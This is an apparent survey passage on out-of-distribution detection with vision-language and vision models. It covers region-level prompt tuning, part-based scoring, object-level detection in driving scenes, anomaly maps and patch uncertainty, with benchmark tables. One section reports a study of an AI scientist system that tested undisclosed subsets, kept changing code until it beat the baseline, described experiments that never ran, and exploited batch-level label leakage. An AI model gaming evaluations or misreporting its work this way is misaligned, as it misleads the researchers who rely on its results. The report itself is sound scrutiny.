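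To counter this, LoCoOp ranks all 1,000 class names for each region of a training image. If the image's true class is not among the top 200, the region counts as OOD. The training loss is

L = L_CoOp − λ H(p_j)

where p_j contains the class probabilities of such a region, H is their entropy, and λ is 0.25. (This λ is unrelated to the one in GL-MCM.) Minimising the loss raises the entropy, so the region becomes about equally similar to every class name. The cut-off of 200 leaves room for related classes. A husky's paw could belong to any of ImageNet's many dog breeds, so "husky" may rank well below first for that region without the region being background. Results changed little with the cut-off except near the extremes, where either every region or no region counts as OOD.

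Maximum entropy does not require a region to be dissimilar to the class names. A region with a similarity of 0.3 to every name has the same entropy as one with a similarity of 0.1 to every name. *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching* (Chen, Fang and Xue) criticises LoCoOp for this. The objection matters little if the detector uses MCM for scoring, because MCM also depends only on differences between similarities.

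The table shows what each part of the method contributes on ImageNet-1k.

| Prompts and score | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp, MCM | 44.8% / 90.0% | 36.8% / 91.9% |
| LoCoOp, MCM | 40.2% / 91.5% | 34.0% / 92.7% |
| CoOp, GL-MCM | 36.6% / 90.3% | 30.7% / 91.8% |
| LoCoOp, GL-MCM | 33.5% / 92.1% | 28.7% / 93.5% |

*FPR95 / AUROC.*

Training on background regions lowers FPR95 by 2 to 5 points. Switching the score from MCM to GL-MCM lowers it by 5 to 8 points without any training. Trained on one image per class, LoCoOp is only two points better than GL-MCM with the ordinary prompt. However, the extra loss term lengthens training only modestly, to about 1.4 times as long as for CoOp.

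LoCoOp's rule for finding background also selects parts of the labelled object by mistake. In *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show ImageNet photographs in which such parts make up large portions of the supposed background. Training then teaches the model to match those parts less closely to the object's name. The researchers found more of these errors in images that the model classified with low confidence.

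They then split the training images into a confident and an uncertain group and trained LoCoOp on each. The prompts learned from the uncertain group were much worse at detecting OOD images. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the faulty regions, because uncertain images may also be worse examples of their classes.

The remedy, self-calibrated tuning, weights the two parts of the loss by p, the probability that the model gives to the true class:

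L = (1 − p) × L_CoOp − p × λ H(p_j)

If p is 0.9, the background term keeps 90% of its strength and the classification term 10%. If p is 0.2, the classification term keeps 80% and the background term only 20%, so doubtful background regions have little effect on the result. Yu and colleagues report that FPR95 on ImageNet-1k is about three points lower than with the best earlier method. The change adds no settings to tune.

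### Training prompts for unfamiliar regions

LoCoOp uses the same prompts for whole images and regions, although a region often shows only part of an object, such as an ear or a wheel. *Local-Prompt* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ordinary prompt for the whole image and trains a second set of prompts for regions. It also trains negative prompts, which serve as learned outside words for regions.

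The examples for the negative prompts come from random crops of the training images. The method compares each crop with the image's true class. The most similar crops become positive examples and the least similar become negative ones. For a positive example of class y, the loss is

L_pos = −log [ T_k(y) / ( Σ_c T_k(c) + Σ_n T_k(n) ) ]

Here T_k(c) is the sum of the k largest values of exp(cos / τ) across regions for class c, and the second sum is over the negative prompts n. For a negative example, the negative prompts move to the numerator. Another term keeps the negative prompts different from one another.

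At test time, Local-Prompt adds the mean of the k highest region probabilities to the MCM score, instead of adding only the highest one. Zeng and colleagues, who call the resulting score R-MCM, report an FPR95 5.2 points below that of the best earlier method with four images per class. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, Local-Prompt led LoCoOp by 3.8 points with four images per class but only 0.4 with sixteen.

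The many crops make training slow because each needs its own pass through the encoder. Chen and colleagues' method, Intra-Image Mining, gets both positive and negative examples from a single pass. It ranks the 196 regions of a training image by their similarity to the true class, uses the top 50 as positive examples and the next 50 as negative examples for 300 negative prompts, and ignores the rest. Regions just below the top should be harder to distinguish from the object than distant background, and so more useful for training. Under identical settings, training took 26 minutes, compared with 275 for Local-Prompt.

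The fixed numbers of positive and negative examples are a weakness. If a husky covers 120 regions, all 50 negative examples show the husky. If it covers only 10, most of the positive examples show background. Yu and colleagues found the same kind of error in LoCoOp, but the results are still good.

| Method | 4 images per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 31.5% / 92.7% | 28.7% / 93.5% |
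| Local-Prompt | 27.7% / 93.5% | 28.3% / 93.6% |
| Intra-Image Mining | 23.2% / 94.7% | 21.4% / 95.3% |

*FPR95 / AUROC on ImageNet-1k.*

Part of the improvement comes from a new score, Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching (S-MCM). It adds a third term to R-MCM, for which the softmax runs over the regions instead of the class names:

q_ik = exp(cos(z_i, t_k) / τ) / Σ_h exp(cos(z_h, t_k) / τ)

This value is high if class name k matches region i better than it matches the rest of the image. Suppose "husky" has a similarity of 0.30 to 50 regions and 0.20 to the other 146. Each of the 50 then gets a value of 0.0055. If a texture matched "husky" at 0.30 everywhere, each region would get 1/196, or 0.0051. The term therefore lowers the score of uniform surfaces, but it would also lower the score of a known animal that fills the frame. On Textures, the full method has an FPR95 of 33.8%, compared with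 47.9% for Local-Prompt, which fits this explanation.

With the same prompts from Intra-Image Mining, FPR95 was 32.9% with GL-MCM, 25.1% with R-MCM and 21.4% with S-MCM. Intra-Image Mining's FPR95 is 6.9 points lower than Local-Prompt's with 16 images per class. About 3.2 of these points come from the training, because they remain when both methods use R-MCM, and 3.7 come from replacing R-MCM with S-MCM.

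Chen and colleagues also tested the two halves of ImageNet's class list separately. The first 500 classes are mostly animals and other natural things, and the last 500 are mostly man-made objects.

| Method | Mostly natural | Mostly man-made |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 14.7% | 49.2% |
| GL-MCM | 13.8% | 40.9% |
| Intra-Image Mining, 16 images per class | 5.4% | 26.3% |

*FPR95; lower is better.*

They attribute the difference between the halves to the names of man-made objects, whose text vectors lie closer together. This closeness does not explain why GL-MCM improves on MCM by 8.3 points in one half and only 0.9 in the other. Photographs of man-made objects probably contain more unlisted things, such as the person beside a stretcher, and region scores should help most with such images.

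### Replacing the maximum

Even without training, R-MCM reduces the influence of a single region that scores high by chance. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1k, it had an FPR95 of 33.6% using only CLIP's ordinary prompt, compared with 35.5% for GL-MCM.

Miyai and colleagues tried another kind of average. They assigned every region to its best-matching class, averaged the probabilities within each class, and added the highest class average to MCM. This also gave 33.6% on ImageNet-1k, but on Pascal-VOC it raised FPR95 from 31.1% to 37.9%. It doesn't fully remove the problem either, because the average for a class with only one region is just that region's probability.

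A more elaborate alternative, Entropy-Weighted Local Concept Matching (ELCM), comes from a paper that an AI system wrote. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, gave their system the GL-MCM paper and its code. The system proposed a change, programmed it, ran the experiments and wrote them up. ELCM computes its region score as follows:

1. It calculates the entropy of each region's class probabilities and discards the quarter of regions with the highest entropy.
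2. It multiplies each remaining region's highest probability by a factor that is larger when the best class is well ahead of the next two.
3. It keeps the 16 regions with the highest results.
4. It adds these up, with weights that fall from 1 for the regions with the lowest entropy to 0.1 for those with the highest.

The final score is MCM plus half of this sum. At τ = 1, entropy is close to log K minus half the variance of a region's similarities, so the first step keeps the regions whose similarities vary most across class names. Entropy is useful here only for choosing and weighting regions; when the GL-MCM researchers used it as the score itself, FPR95 on ImageNet-1k was 80%.

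The AI-written paper gives ELCM an FPR95 of 29.8% and an AUROC of 91.9%, compared with 35.0% and 91.3% for GL-MCM. There are several reasons to doubt the improvement:

- **Small samples.** The human researchers note that the system tested only a subset of the images and did not say so in the paper. A reviewer of an earlier version with the same main results put the number at 100 images per dataset. With so few, the four-set average has a standard error of about two points.
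- **Possibly different samples.** ELCM's FPR95 values on the four OOD sets are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 images each. The values for GL-MCM, such as 17.2% and 36.6%, require at least 500. The two methods were probably not tested on the same images.
- **Selection.** The system keeps changing its code until the result beats the baseline, for up to 50 rounds. Of about ten ideas per baseline paper, only one succeeded. Such a search favours lucky results.
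- **Unsupported explanations.** The paper calls the factor in step 2 crucial, but switching it off left FPR95 at exactly 29.75%. One subsection describes experiments that never took place, and another tests the removal of a component that the code did not contain.

The risk report also describes invalid improvements in other attempts to extend GL-MCM. The system often normalised scores within each batch of images. Since every batch in the test code contained either only ID or only OOD images, the batch averages revealed which kind each image was. The human researchers say that none of the three papers they released has this kind of leak. The Agents4Science conference, which accepts papers with AI authors, rejected ELCM after three AI reviewers each rated it a borderline reject. Weighting regions by entropy may still be a good idea, but it needs to be tested on the full datasets.

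### Scoring the parts of an object

In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose using the functional parts of an object, such as the body and handle of a basket, as the unit for detection instead of whole images or single patches. They argue that a global vector hides small differences, while a single patch is noisy and often contains traces of its surroundings. Averaging over a part removes some of the noise without blending the part into the rest of the image.

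The CoOD method uses a language model to list the visible parts of every known class. In a test image, it locates the object and its parts using maps of where CLIP responds most strongly to each name. It then enlarges the object and, for each part, blurs everything else and encodes the result as a vector.

The Component Shift Score combines the match to the class with the matches to its parts:

CSS = max_y P(y | x) × (1 / n_y) Σ_p P(p | x_p)

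Here n_y is the number of parts of class y, and x_p is the image with only part p left sharp. A bucket may resemble a basket overall, but its smooth body is a poor match for the basket's woven body, which lowers the average.

The second score, the Compositional Consistency Score, measures whether the parts are in a familiar arrangement. The method matches patches from each part with patches in a small set of ID images, about 1% of the training data. It then finds the shift, rotation and stretch that best align the two arrangements. The score is high when matching patches look alike and end up close together. For example, a cup has a body and a handle like a basket's, but its handle is in the wrong place for a basket. CoOD adds this score to the first with a weight of 0.2 to 0.5.

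Liu and colleagues use a simple model to support the use of parts. Their model assumes that each part appears to be present with one probability in ID images and a lower one in OOD images, independently of the other parts. With n parts, the difference between the average number that appear in ID images and in OOD images grows in proportion to n, while the random spread grows only with √n. Using more parts should therefore separate ID from OOD images better, though less so if the parts tend to appear together.

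The model predicts gradual improvement, so it doesn't explain why adding the first part produced nearly all of the gain in the paper's own experiment. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, FPR95 was 73.0% with no parts, 18.7% with one, 15.8% with four and 21.3% with twelve.

### Region and image-level methods on equal terms

Liu and colleagues tested many detectors with the same CLIP-B/16 model, image processing and sampling. They used the standard test and a much harder one, in which about half the species in each group of related CUB birds were ID and the rest were OOD. CoOD-F in the table is a faster version of CoOD that uses the part names but compares them only with the global feature.

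| Method | What it adds to MCM | ImageNet-1k | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | 37.6% / 90.2% | 73.0% / 75.4% |
| GL-MCM | Regions | 35.7% / 91.0% | 76.3% / 73.5% |
| EOE | Outside words | 26.2% / 93.3% | 73.0% / 77.8% |
| NegLabel | Outside words | 25.4% / 94.2% | 74.8% / 76.3% |
| CSP | Outside words | 22.3% / 95.7% | 83.5% / 76.5% |
| CoOD-F | Names of parts | 17.9% / 95.4% | 31.7% / 92.1% |
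| CoOD | Names and images of parts | 18.6% / 96.2% | 22.7% / 95.2% |
| CoOD with EOE's words | Names and images of parts, outside words | 11.8% / 97.4% | 18.4% / 96.4% |

*FPR95 / AUROC.*

On ImageNet-1k, GL-MCM is far behind the methods that use outside words, and it leads MCM by only 1.9 points, compared with 7.5 in the original tests. On CUB, it does worse than MCM. A patch of feathers can match a known species well even if the bird belongs to an unlisted one, and the highest region score is then high enough for the image to be accepted.

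CoOD beats all the other methods on both tests, but scoring regions accounts for only part of its advantage. On ImageNet-1k, CoOD-F, which doesn't examine any part of the image separately, has a slightly lower FPR95 than the full method. On CUB, using the names of the parts lowers FPR95 by 41 points, and examining the parts themselves lowers it by another 9. The main benefit seems to come from describing the known classes in more detail.

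Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the use of parts rather than language. When they replaced the names with groups of similar image fragments, CoOD's FPR95 on CUB rose by only 9.5 points. This shows that the descriptions need not be words, but the fragments also add detail about the known classes. When they made the language model include at least one rare or false part for every class, FPR95 rose by just 0.6 points. The method is evidently robust to poor descriptions, so it is harder to tell which information in them helps.

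Examining the parts matters more when an object is unfamiliar because of how its parts are arranged. Liu and colleagues regrouped ImageNet classes so that ID and OOD objects had similar parts in different arrangements. FPR95 was 78.0% for MCM, 83.4% for CoOD-F and 66.7% for CoOD. They also generated images of objects with a part in an impossible position, and on these FPR95 was 95.5%, 58.0% and 46.4% respectively. CoOD-F has no information about arrangement, so something else must explain why it did much better than MCM on the generated images, possibly that those images look different from photographs.

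Region-based training and outside words don't always work well together. With prompts from LoCoOp, NegLabel's FPR95 on ImageNet-1k doubled from 25.4% to 50.9%, and CSP's rose from 22.3% to 47.5%. But CoOD's version with outside words improved from 11.8% to 10.1%.

The full CoOD method is slow, processing 1.5 images per second on Liu and colleagues' hardware, compared with 85 for CoOD-F and 89 for MCM. It also needs a set of ID images to compare arrangements against. For broad class lists like ImageNet's, CoOD-F offers most of the benefit with little extra computation. The full method is worth considering for closely related classes or unusual arrangements of familiar parts.

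## Can a model find an unfamiliar object inside a familiar scene?

A model can often find an unfamiliar object in a familiar scene, but the usual error rates leave out many failures. In some driving tests, the best object-level detectors mistake only about 4 to 5% of unknown objects for known ones, though those tests count only objects that already have a box around them. Anomaly maps need no boxes because they score every pixel. The best ones wrongly flag about 4% of normal pixels on one road benchmark. A map that does well on the road surface can still produce mostly false alarms over the whole frame.

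Suppose a mattress has fallen onto an ordinary road. A photograph of the scene still shows asphalt, cars and trees, so a detector that scores the whole image will probably classify it as in-distribution (ID). A driving system also needs to know where the mattress is. It can get this from a box around the object, labeled ID or OOD, or from an anomaly map.

### Why scoring a crop falls short

Object-level detection usually starts with an ordinary object detector trained on a fixed list of classes, such as car, person and bus. The detector draws boxes and gives each one a class from the list. If it draws a box around a mattress and labels it "car", a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) score should reject that box.

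The standard test uses object detectors trained on Pascal-VOC or on BDD100K, a collection of driving images. The unknown objects come from parts of MS-COCO and OpenImages that are meant to contain none of the known classes. FPR95 works as before, but counts boxes instead of whole images.

The simplest way to use CLIP is to crop each box and apply MCM to it. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 95.6% for this approach, with BDD100K as ID and MS-COCO as OOD, and 96.8% for GL-MCM, which adds region scores. Both are slightly worse than the 95% that random scores would give.

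CLIP learned from whole photographs, and a crop from a driving scene looks very different. A distant car 30 pixels wide has to be enlarged about sevenfold to fill CLIP's 224-pixel input, and it may also be dark or half hidden. Such a crop matches "car" poorly, so the threshold has to be very low to accept 95% of known objects, and most unknown objects then pass too. Cropping also removes the surroundings that might have helped identify the object.

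### How RUNA adds context and aligns the crops

RUNA, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RUNA*, introduced for this task, gives CLIP two views of each object. One encoder receives the crop and the other receives the whole image with a light blur that is meant to make the object stand out. RUNA averages the two outputs and projects the result into the space of the text vectors:

v = P( λ v_crop + (1 − λ) v_image ), with λ = 0.5

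The object's uncertainty is the negative of its highest cosine similarity to any known class name. Zhang and colleagues chose this score after noticing that MCM improved as they sharpened the softmax. The raw maximum keeps the overall level of similarity, which softmax removes at any temperature, so it is not the limit of that trend, as they assumed. On BDD100K, with both views and OpenImages as OOD, it still had a lower FPR95 than MCM (29.4% versus 45.4%).

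The step called regional uncertainty alignment also uses ten labelled objects per class. It trains only the projection layer for the crops, with a loss that moves each crop towards its own class name and away from the other known names:

L = −Σ log [ exp(cos(v_crop, t_y) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(v_crop, t_j) / τ) ]

No unknown objects are needed. If the known crops match their names better, the threshold can rise, and fewer unknown objects pass.

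| Views scored | BDD100K as ID | Pascal-VOC as ID |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | 58.1% / 62.2% | 42.8% / 55.3% |
| Whole image | 31.8% / 39.2% | 39.2% / 52.5% |
| Both | 29.4% / 37.0% | 39.0% / 51.4% |
| Crop, after training | 15.7% / 22.1% | 30.8% / 34.3% |
| Both, after training | 10.0% / 16.9% | 26.1% / 30.7% |

*FPR95 with OpenImages / MS-COCO as OOD; lower is better.*

On BDD100K, the whole image alone does far better than the crop, even though the task is about single objects. Görnhardt and colleagues point out that known and unknown objects never appear in the same image in this test. The known objects come from driving scenes and the unknown ones mostly from other kinds of photograph, so a whole-image feature can separate the two collections without relying on the object itself, which probably explains the result. On Pascal-VOC, whose photographs resemble those of the OOD sets more closely,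 the whole image beats the crop by only about three points.

This shortcut would not help with the mattress, because the rest of the image is an ordinary road. The results for the trained crop alone (15.7% and 22.1%) are therefore probably a better guide to such a case than the results for both views.

### How UNI-OOD handles objects and whole images together

*UNI-OOD*, presented at CVPR 2026, criticises RUNA for its coarse global representations. RUNA uses only one vector per view, which discards the detail in the patch tokens, and it blurs the background regardless of its content.

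Li, Motamedi and colleagues (2026), in *UNI-OOD*, use two copies of CLIP's image and text encoders, one for the object and one for its background. For the mattress, the steps are as follows:

1. The object encoder receives the crop. Each patch gets a weight that is high if the class token attends to it and if it matches the class name under consideration. A small convolutional network combines the weighted patches, keeping their positions, and a further network merges the result with the class token.
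2. The background encoder receives the image with the mattress masked out. The weights here depend on how strongly the mattress's class token attends to each part of the background.
3. A separate attention step combines the names of possible background objects into one text vector, which helps to weight the background patches.
4. The model adds the object and background vectors, projects the sum, and compares it with each known class name. If the highest similarity is below the threshold, the object counts as OOD.

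Training adjusts only the small networks that combine the tokens, and CLIP stays fixed. The same design handles image-level detection by treating a photograph as a scene with one object. ImageNet's images don't come with bounding boxes for this purpose, so an existing detector, OWLv2, supplies them.

| ID and OOD | RUNA | UNI-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K and OpenImages | 8.6% / 97.1% | 3.7% / 98.5% |
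| BDD100K and MS-COCO | 15.2% / 94.1% | 11.3% / 95.9% |
| Pascal-VOC and OpenImages | 22.4% / 94.1% | 14.3% / 96.3% |
| Pascal-VOC and MS-COCO | 28.4% / 92.9% | 22.2% / 95.1% |

*FPR95 / AUROC, with ten labelled examples per class. RUNA's results come from the UNI-OOD comparison and differ slightly from the original ones.*

On BDD100K and OpenImages, removing the attention weights on the object's patches raised FPR95 from 3.7% to 6.9%, and removing those on the background raised it to 6.2%. Joining the names of the background objects with commas, instead of combining their vectors, raised it to 12.7%. These tests still take known and unknown objects from different collections, so a model could again use the background as a shortcut.

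On the standard image-level test with ImageNet-1k, UNI-OOD had an average FPR95 of 15.9% with 16 images per class, lower than RUNA's 26.6% and the 21.4% of Intra-Image Mining, the best of the region-trained prompts. Handling both tasks therefore doesn't seem to weaken image-level detection.

### Checking a box with another detector

Other methods check the label on a box without training on the known objects. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RONIN, which removes the object and uses an image generator to paint in an object of the predicted class. If the detector labelled a mattress "car", the generated car should look very different from the mattress. RONIN had an FPR95 of 25.4% with Pascal-VOC as ID and MS-COCO as OOD.

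Görnhardt and colleagues instead give the predicted class name to SAM3, a large model that finds objects from a text prompt. If SAM3 finds a car whose overlap with the box is at least 0.2, the object counts as known. Otherwise, it counts as OOD. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

With Pascal-VOC as ID, this gave an FPR95 of 6.6% on MS-COCO and 16.5% on OpenImages. With BDD100K as ID, the values were 4.6% and 5.0%. These results are very good for a method that wasn't trained on the ID classes. However, they come from a different object detector and smaller samples than UNI-OOD's, so ranking the two directly would be unreliable.

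The SAM3 method also works better than RONIN on small objects and badly placed boxes. On small objects, its FPR95 was 21.7%, compared with 87.0% for RONIN. When the researchers randomly shifted the corners of the boxes, RONIN's FPR95 rose from 27.8% to 34.6%, while the SAM3 method's stayed at 6.6%.

### The objects that never get a box

None of these scores can flag the mattress if the object detector doesn't draw a box around it. Detectors often fail this way because they learn to ignore everything outside their class list. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 59% of the images in one OOD set had no boxes. Such images do not affect FPR95 or AUROC.

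If a detector boxes 40% of the obstacles and the OOD score rejects 95% of those boxes, the system flags only 38% of the obstacles, even though FPR95 is 5%. Montoya and colleagues therefore add unknown recall, the share of labelled unknown objects that the system finds and flags. Across three families of detector and a range of older OOD scores, unknown recall averaged about 14% for objects similar to the known classes and 3 to 9% for the most dissimilar ones. A mattress may be easy to distinguish from a car, but a detector trained on cars is also less likely to box it than an object that looks more like a car.

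The labels have problems too. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that up to 13% of the objects in the OOD test sets belong to known classes. If 13% of the boxes in an OOD test set were mislabelled like this, a score that separated known from unknown objects perfectly would have an FPR95 of about 13%. A much lower value would suggest that the score was separating the boxes by the photo collection they came from.

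Wu and colleagues also train object detectors not to box unknown objects, which reduced false detections by 91% for one model on BDD100K. This prevents the system from labeling the mattress a car, but it does not alert the driver that something is on the road. DetSeg, from *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), instead boxes every object it can find and then removes the known ones, leaving a list of possible obstacles.

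### How patch tokens become an anomaly map

An anomaly map avoids the missing-box problem by scoring the whole image. PixOOD, one of the leading methods, builds its map from the patch tokens of DINOv2, an image-only encoder. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and a faster version for use in vehicles.

For each patch and each known class c, such as road, car or vegetation, PixOOD computes two numbers. One is a classifier's output for the class, and the other is the distance to the nearest of 1,000 typical patches of that class. A likelihood ratio r_c measures how well this pair of numbers fits the class. A lookup function F_c then converts the ratio into the share of training patches of class c that fit no better. The anomaly score is

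s = 1 − max_c F_c(r_c)

If a patch of the mattress fits "car" better than 4% of real car patches do, and fits every other class even less well, its score is 0.96. A patch of asphalt that fits "road" better than 60% of road patches has a score of at most 0.4. Interpolating the patch scores gives every pixel a score.

Text can guide the map as well. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, train a segmentation network so that its features match CLIP's text vectors for 19 known street classes. Their method, VL-Anomaly, combines three measures for each class k:

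s = 1 − max_k ( 0.7 s_conf + 0.2 s_text + 0.1 s_img )

Here s_conf is the segmentation network's confidence, s_text is the similarity between the local feature and the class name, and s_img is CLIP's similarity between the whole image and the class name. The last term is the same everywhere in the image, so it can make some classes more plausible but cannot locate the mattress. In one test, adding it lowered FPR95 only from 9.2% to 8.4%.

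The patch grid limits how small an obstacle the map can show, even if each token represents its own patch faithfully. DINOv2 uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels. In a frame 2,048 pixels wide, a distant mattress 40 pixels wide spans about three patches. If the system shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide to save time, the mattress becomes 12.5 pixels wide, which is narrower than one patch.

de Martino and colleagues tested this on railway images with artificial obstacles. With DINOv3, a newer model with 16 × 16 patches, average precision fell from 56.8% at a width of 1,792 pixels to 10.6% at 640. With DINOv2, it fell only from 43.6% to 39.5%. They blame DINOv3's larger patches, but that cannot be the whole explanation. DINOv2 at 640 pixels has 45 patches across the image and still did much better than DINOv3 at 896 pixels, which has 56 and reached only 24.9%.

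The choice of layer also affects the quality of the maps. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), layers 16 and 21 of DINOv2's 24 layers gave better maps than the last layer.

### What the road benchmarks measure

Pixel-level benchmarks treat anomalies as the positive class, which reverses the usual convention. FPR95 is therefore the share of normal pixels flagged as anomalous when the threshold is set to detect 95% of anomalous pixels. Object-level FPR95 instead measures missed unknown objects. Average precision summarises the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous across thresholds.

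| Benchmark | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | Animals, rocks and other unexpected things on roads |
| SMIYC, anomaly track | 100 test images | Anomalies in road scenes |
| SMIYC, obstacle track | 327 test images | Obstacles on the road |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 100 validation and 275 test images | Small obstacles |

*SMIYC stands for SegmentMeIfYouCan.*

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) uses a DINOv2 backbone and reports strong results on RoadAnomaly, with an FPR95 of 4.0% and an average precision of 94.1%. The table compares its FPR95 with those of PixOOD, VL-Anomaly and Mask2Anomaly, the segmentation method that VL-Anomaly builds on.

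| Method | RoadAnomaly | SMIYC anomaly | SMIYC obstacle | Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 13.2% | 14.6% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| VL-Anomaly | 12.9% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 8.4% |
| PixOOD | 4.3% | 54.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| LARAD | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.07% | 11.6% |

*Pixel-level FPR95; lower is better.*

No method is best on every test. PixOOD does very well on small obstacles but flags more than half of the normal pixels on the SMIYC anomaly track. LARAD has the opposite problem, which Mu and colleagues attribute to its reliance on scene layout. Adding CLIP's text to Mask2Anomaly helps greatly on the anomaly track but raises the false-positive rate (FPR95) on both obstacle tests.

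LARAD is also designed to detect familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone that is normal beside the road but a hazard in the driving lane. Mu and colleagues moved objects from the background of street images onto the road and trained the model on more than 6,000 of these edited images. This raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. That benchmark doesn't isolate misplaced familiar objects, so it is unclear how well the model learned to detect them.

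Several benchmarks ignore everything outside the road region, which makes the results look better than they would in a vehicle. On the LostAndFound dataset, de Martino and colleagues' small version of PixOOD had an FPR95 of 1.8% and an average precision of 87.5% within that region. Over the full frame, FPR95 rose to 70.5% and average precision fell to 0.2%, because the anomaly map contained so many false alarms off the road. One remedy is to search only the road. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this with a road mask and uses CLIP to check the candidate patches that remain.

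Pixel-level metrics also give more weight to large objects. If a scene contains an overturned trailer of 50,000 pixels and a mattress of 400, a map can miss the mattress and still detect 99% of the anomalous pixels. Component-level metrics address this by counting separate objects. On the SMIYC anomaly track, VL-Anomaly had a pixel-level AUROC of 99.7%, but its component-level F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, was 48.7%.

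### Turning a map into one verdict

A method can rank the pixels within an image correctly without ranking whole images correctly, and vice versa. Its map can show the mattress clearly against the road, yet a dark photograph with no unfamiliar objects can still get higher scores overall. A method that raises every pixel's score in unfamiliar images can separate them perfectly from familiar ones without locating anything. The 2019 comparison *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* found that the best pixel-level methods were adapted from image-level methods that were not necessarily the best at their original task.

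The result also depends on how the method reduces the map of patch scores to one number. In an invented example, each map has 10,000 patches, about as many as DINOv2 produces for a full-size LostAndFound frame, and normal patches score 0.10. The mattress covers eight patches that score 0.90, a reflection on a clean road raises one patch to 0.95, and poor light raises every patch of another clean road to 0.12.

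| Image | Mean | Maximum | Mean of top 8 | Mean of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road with mattress | 0.101 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.164 |
| Clean road with reflection | 0.100 | 0.95 | 0.206 | 0.109 |
| Clean road in poor light | 0.120 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.120 |

The mean ranks the dark road as the most unusual because eight patches hardly affect an average over 10,000. It is more useful for changes that affect the whole image, such as fog. The maximum finds small objects, but a single bad patch can determine the image's score. Averaging the top few patches ranks the mattress first if the number of patches roughly suits the size of the object.

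*AnomalyDINO* (2024) measures each DINOv2 patch's distance to the nearest patch in a few normal images, then combines these distances in a way meant to be more robust. In the version described by *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), the image score is the mean of the largest 1% of distances. This averages only two or three of the 256 patches in a 224 × 224 image, which is almost the same as taking the maximum, but it averages 100 patches in the road map above, which dilutes the effect of a small obstacle on the score.

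A threshold chosen for pixels cannot be reused unchanged for whole images. If 4% of normal patches exceed it, an image of a clean road with 10,000 patches contains about 400 false alarms, and a detector that rejects an image based on its highest patch score would reject practically every frame. Even if only one normal patch in 10,000 exceeded the threshold, about 63% of clean frames would trigger an alarm, assuming independent patches.

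## How is the uncertainty of one image patch measured, and does it predict errors?

Estimates of a patch's uncertainty predict errors only weakly. In the most direct test, their rank correlation with the model's error was 0.16 among patches of the same image (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Models that describe images in words also tend to mention more objects that aren't there when an image has highly uncertain patches, and masking those patches reduces these errors. But most of this evidence comes from ordinary or damaged images, so it doesn't show that the measures can detect unfamiliar objects.

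The four measures below estimate how unsure a model is about a patch, whereas the anomaly maps in the previous section compare each patch with known classes.

| Measure | Kind of uncertainty it targets | Extra cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the patch's class probabilities | Both, without separating them | Almost none |
| Variance of the token under dropout | Epistemic | One forward pass per sample, up to 1,000 |
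| Shift of the token under a small perturbation | Epistemic, indirectly | About 100 forward and backward passes |
| Predicted loss | Mainly aleatoric | Almost none, after training a small network |

### Entropy of a patch's class probabilities

If p_ik is the softmax probability of class name k for the region feature of patch i, the patch's entropy is

H_i = −Σ_k p_ik log p_ik

Computing a patch's entropy requires only the similarities that region scores already use. However, most patches in an ordinary photograph show things that are not on the class list. Suppose the list is husky, beagle and poodle and the temperature is 0.01. A patch of sky might have similarities of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.17 to these classes, and a patch of the husky's paw 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. Both patches have an entropy of 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10. A patch of the husky's face with similarities of 0.30, 0.24 and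 0.22 has an entropy of 0.02.

CLIP has surely learned what sky looks like, so the sky's high value comes from the class list rather than a gap in what the model has learned. A patch of a teapot could get the same value. This ambiguity probably contributed to Miyai and colleagues' poor result when they used region entropy as an image's score.

### Variance under dropout

The repeated dropout passes that ProbVLM uses for whole embeddings, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, also work for single tokens. The uncertainty of a patch is the spread of its token around the average over all T passes:

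V_i = (1/T) Σ_t ‖z_i^(t) − z̄_i‖²

Researchers use this variance to estimate epistemic uncertainty because the pixels stay the same and only the network changes. The slightly different networks should agree on content that the training data covered well and disagree elsewhere. This reasoning is weaker if the encoder was trained without dropout, because the variance then partly reflects how sensitive the network is to dropped units. Tokens with unusually long vectors, a subject of the next section, may also vary more simply because of their length.

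The main drawback is the amount of computation, because a precise variance estimate takes many passes. If a coordinate's values are normally distributed, the typical relative error of its estimated variance with T passes is √(2 / (T − 1)), which is 47% for 10 passes, 14% for 100 and 4% for 1,000. A token has hundreds of coordinates, and summing their variances averages out some of this error, so fewer passes may be enough to rank the patches.

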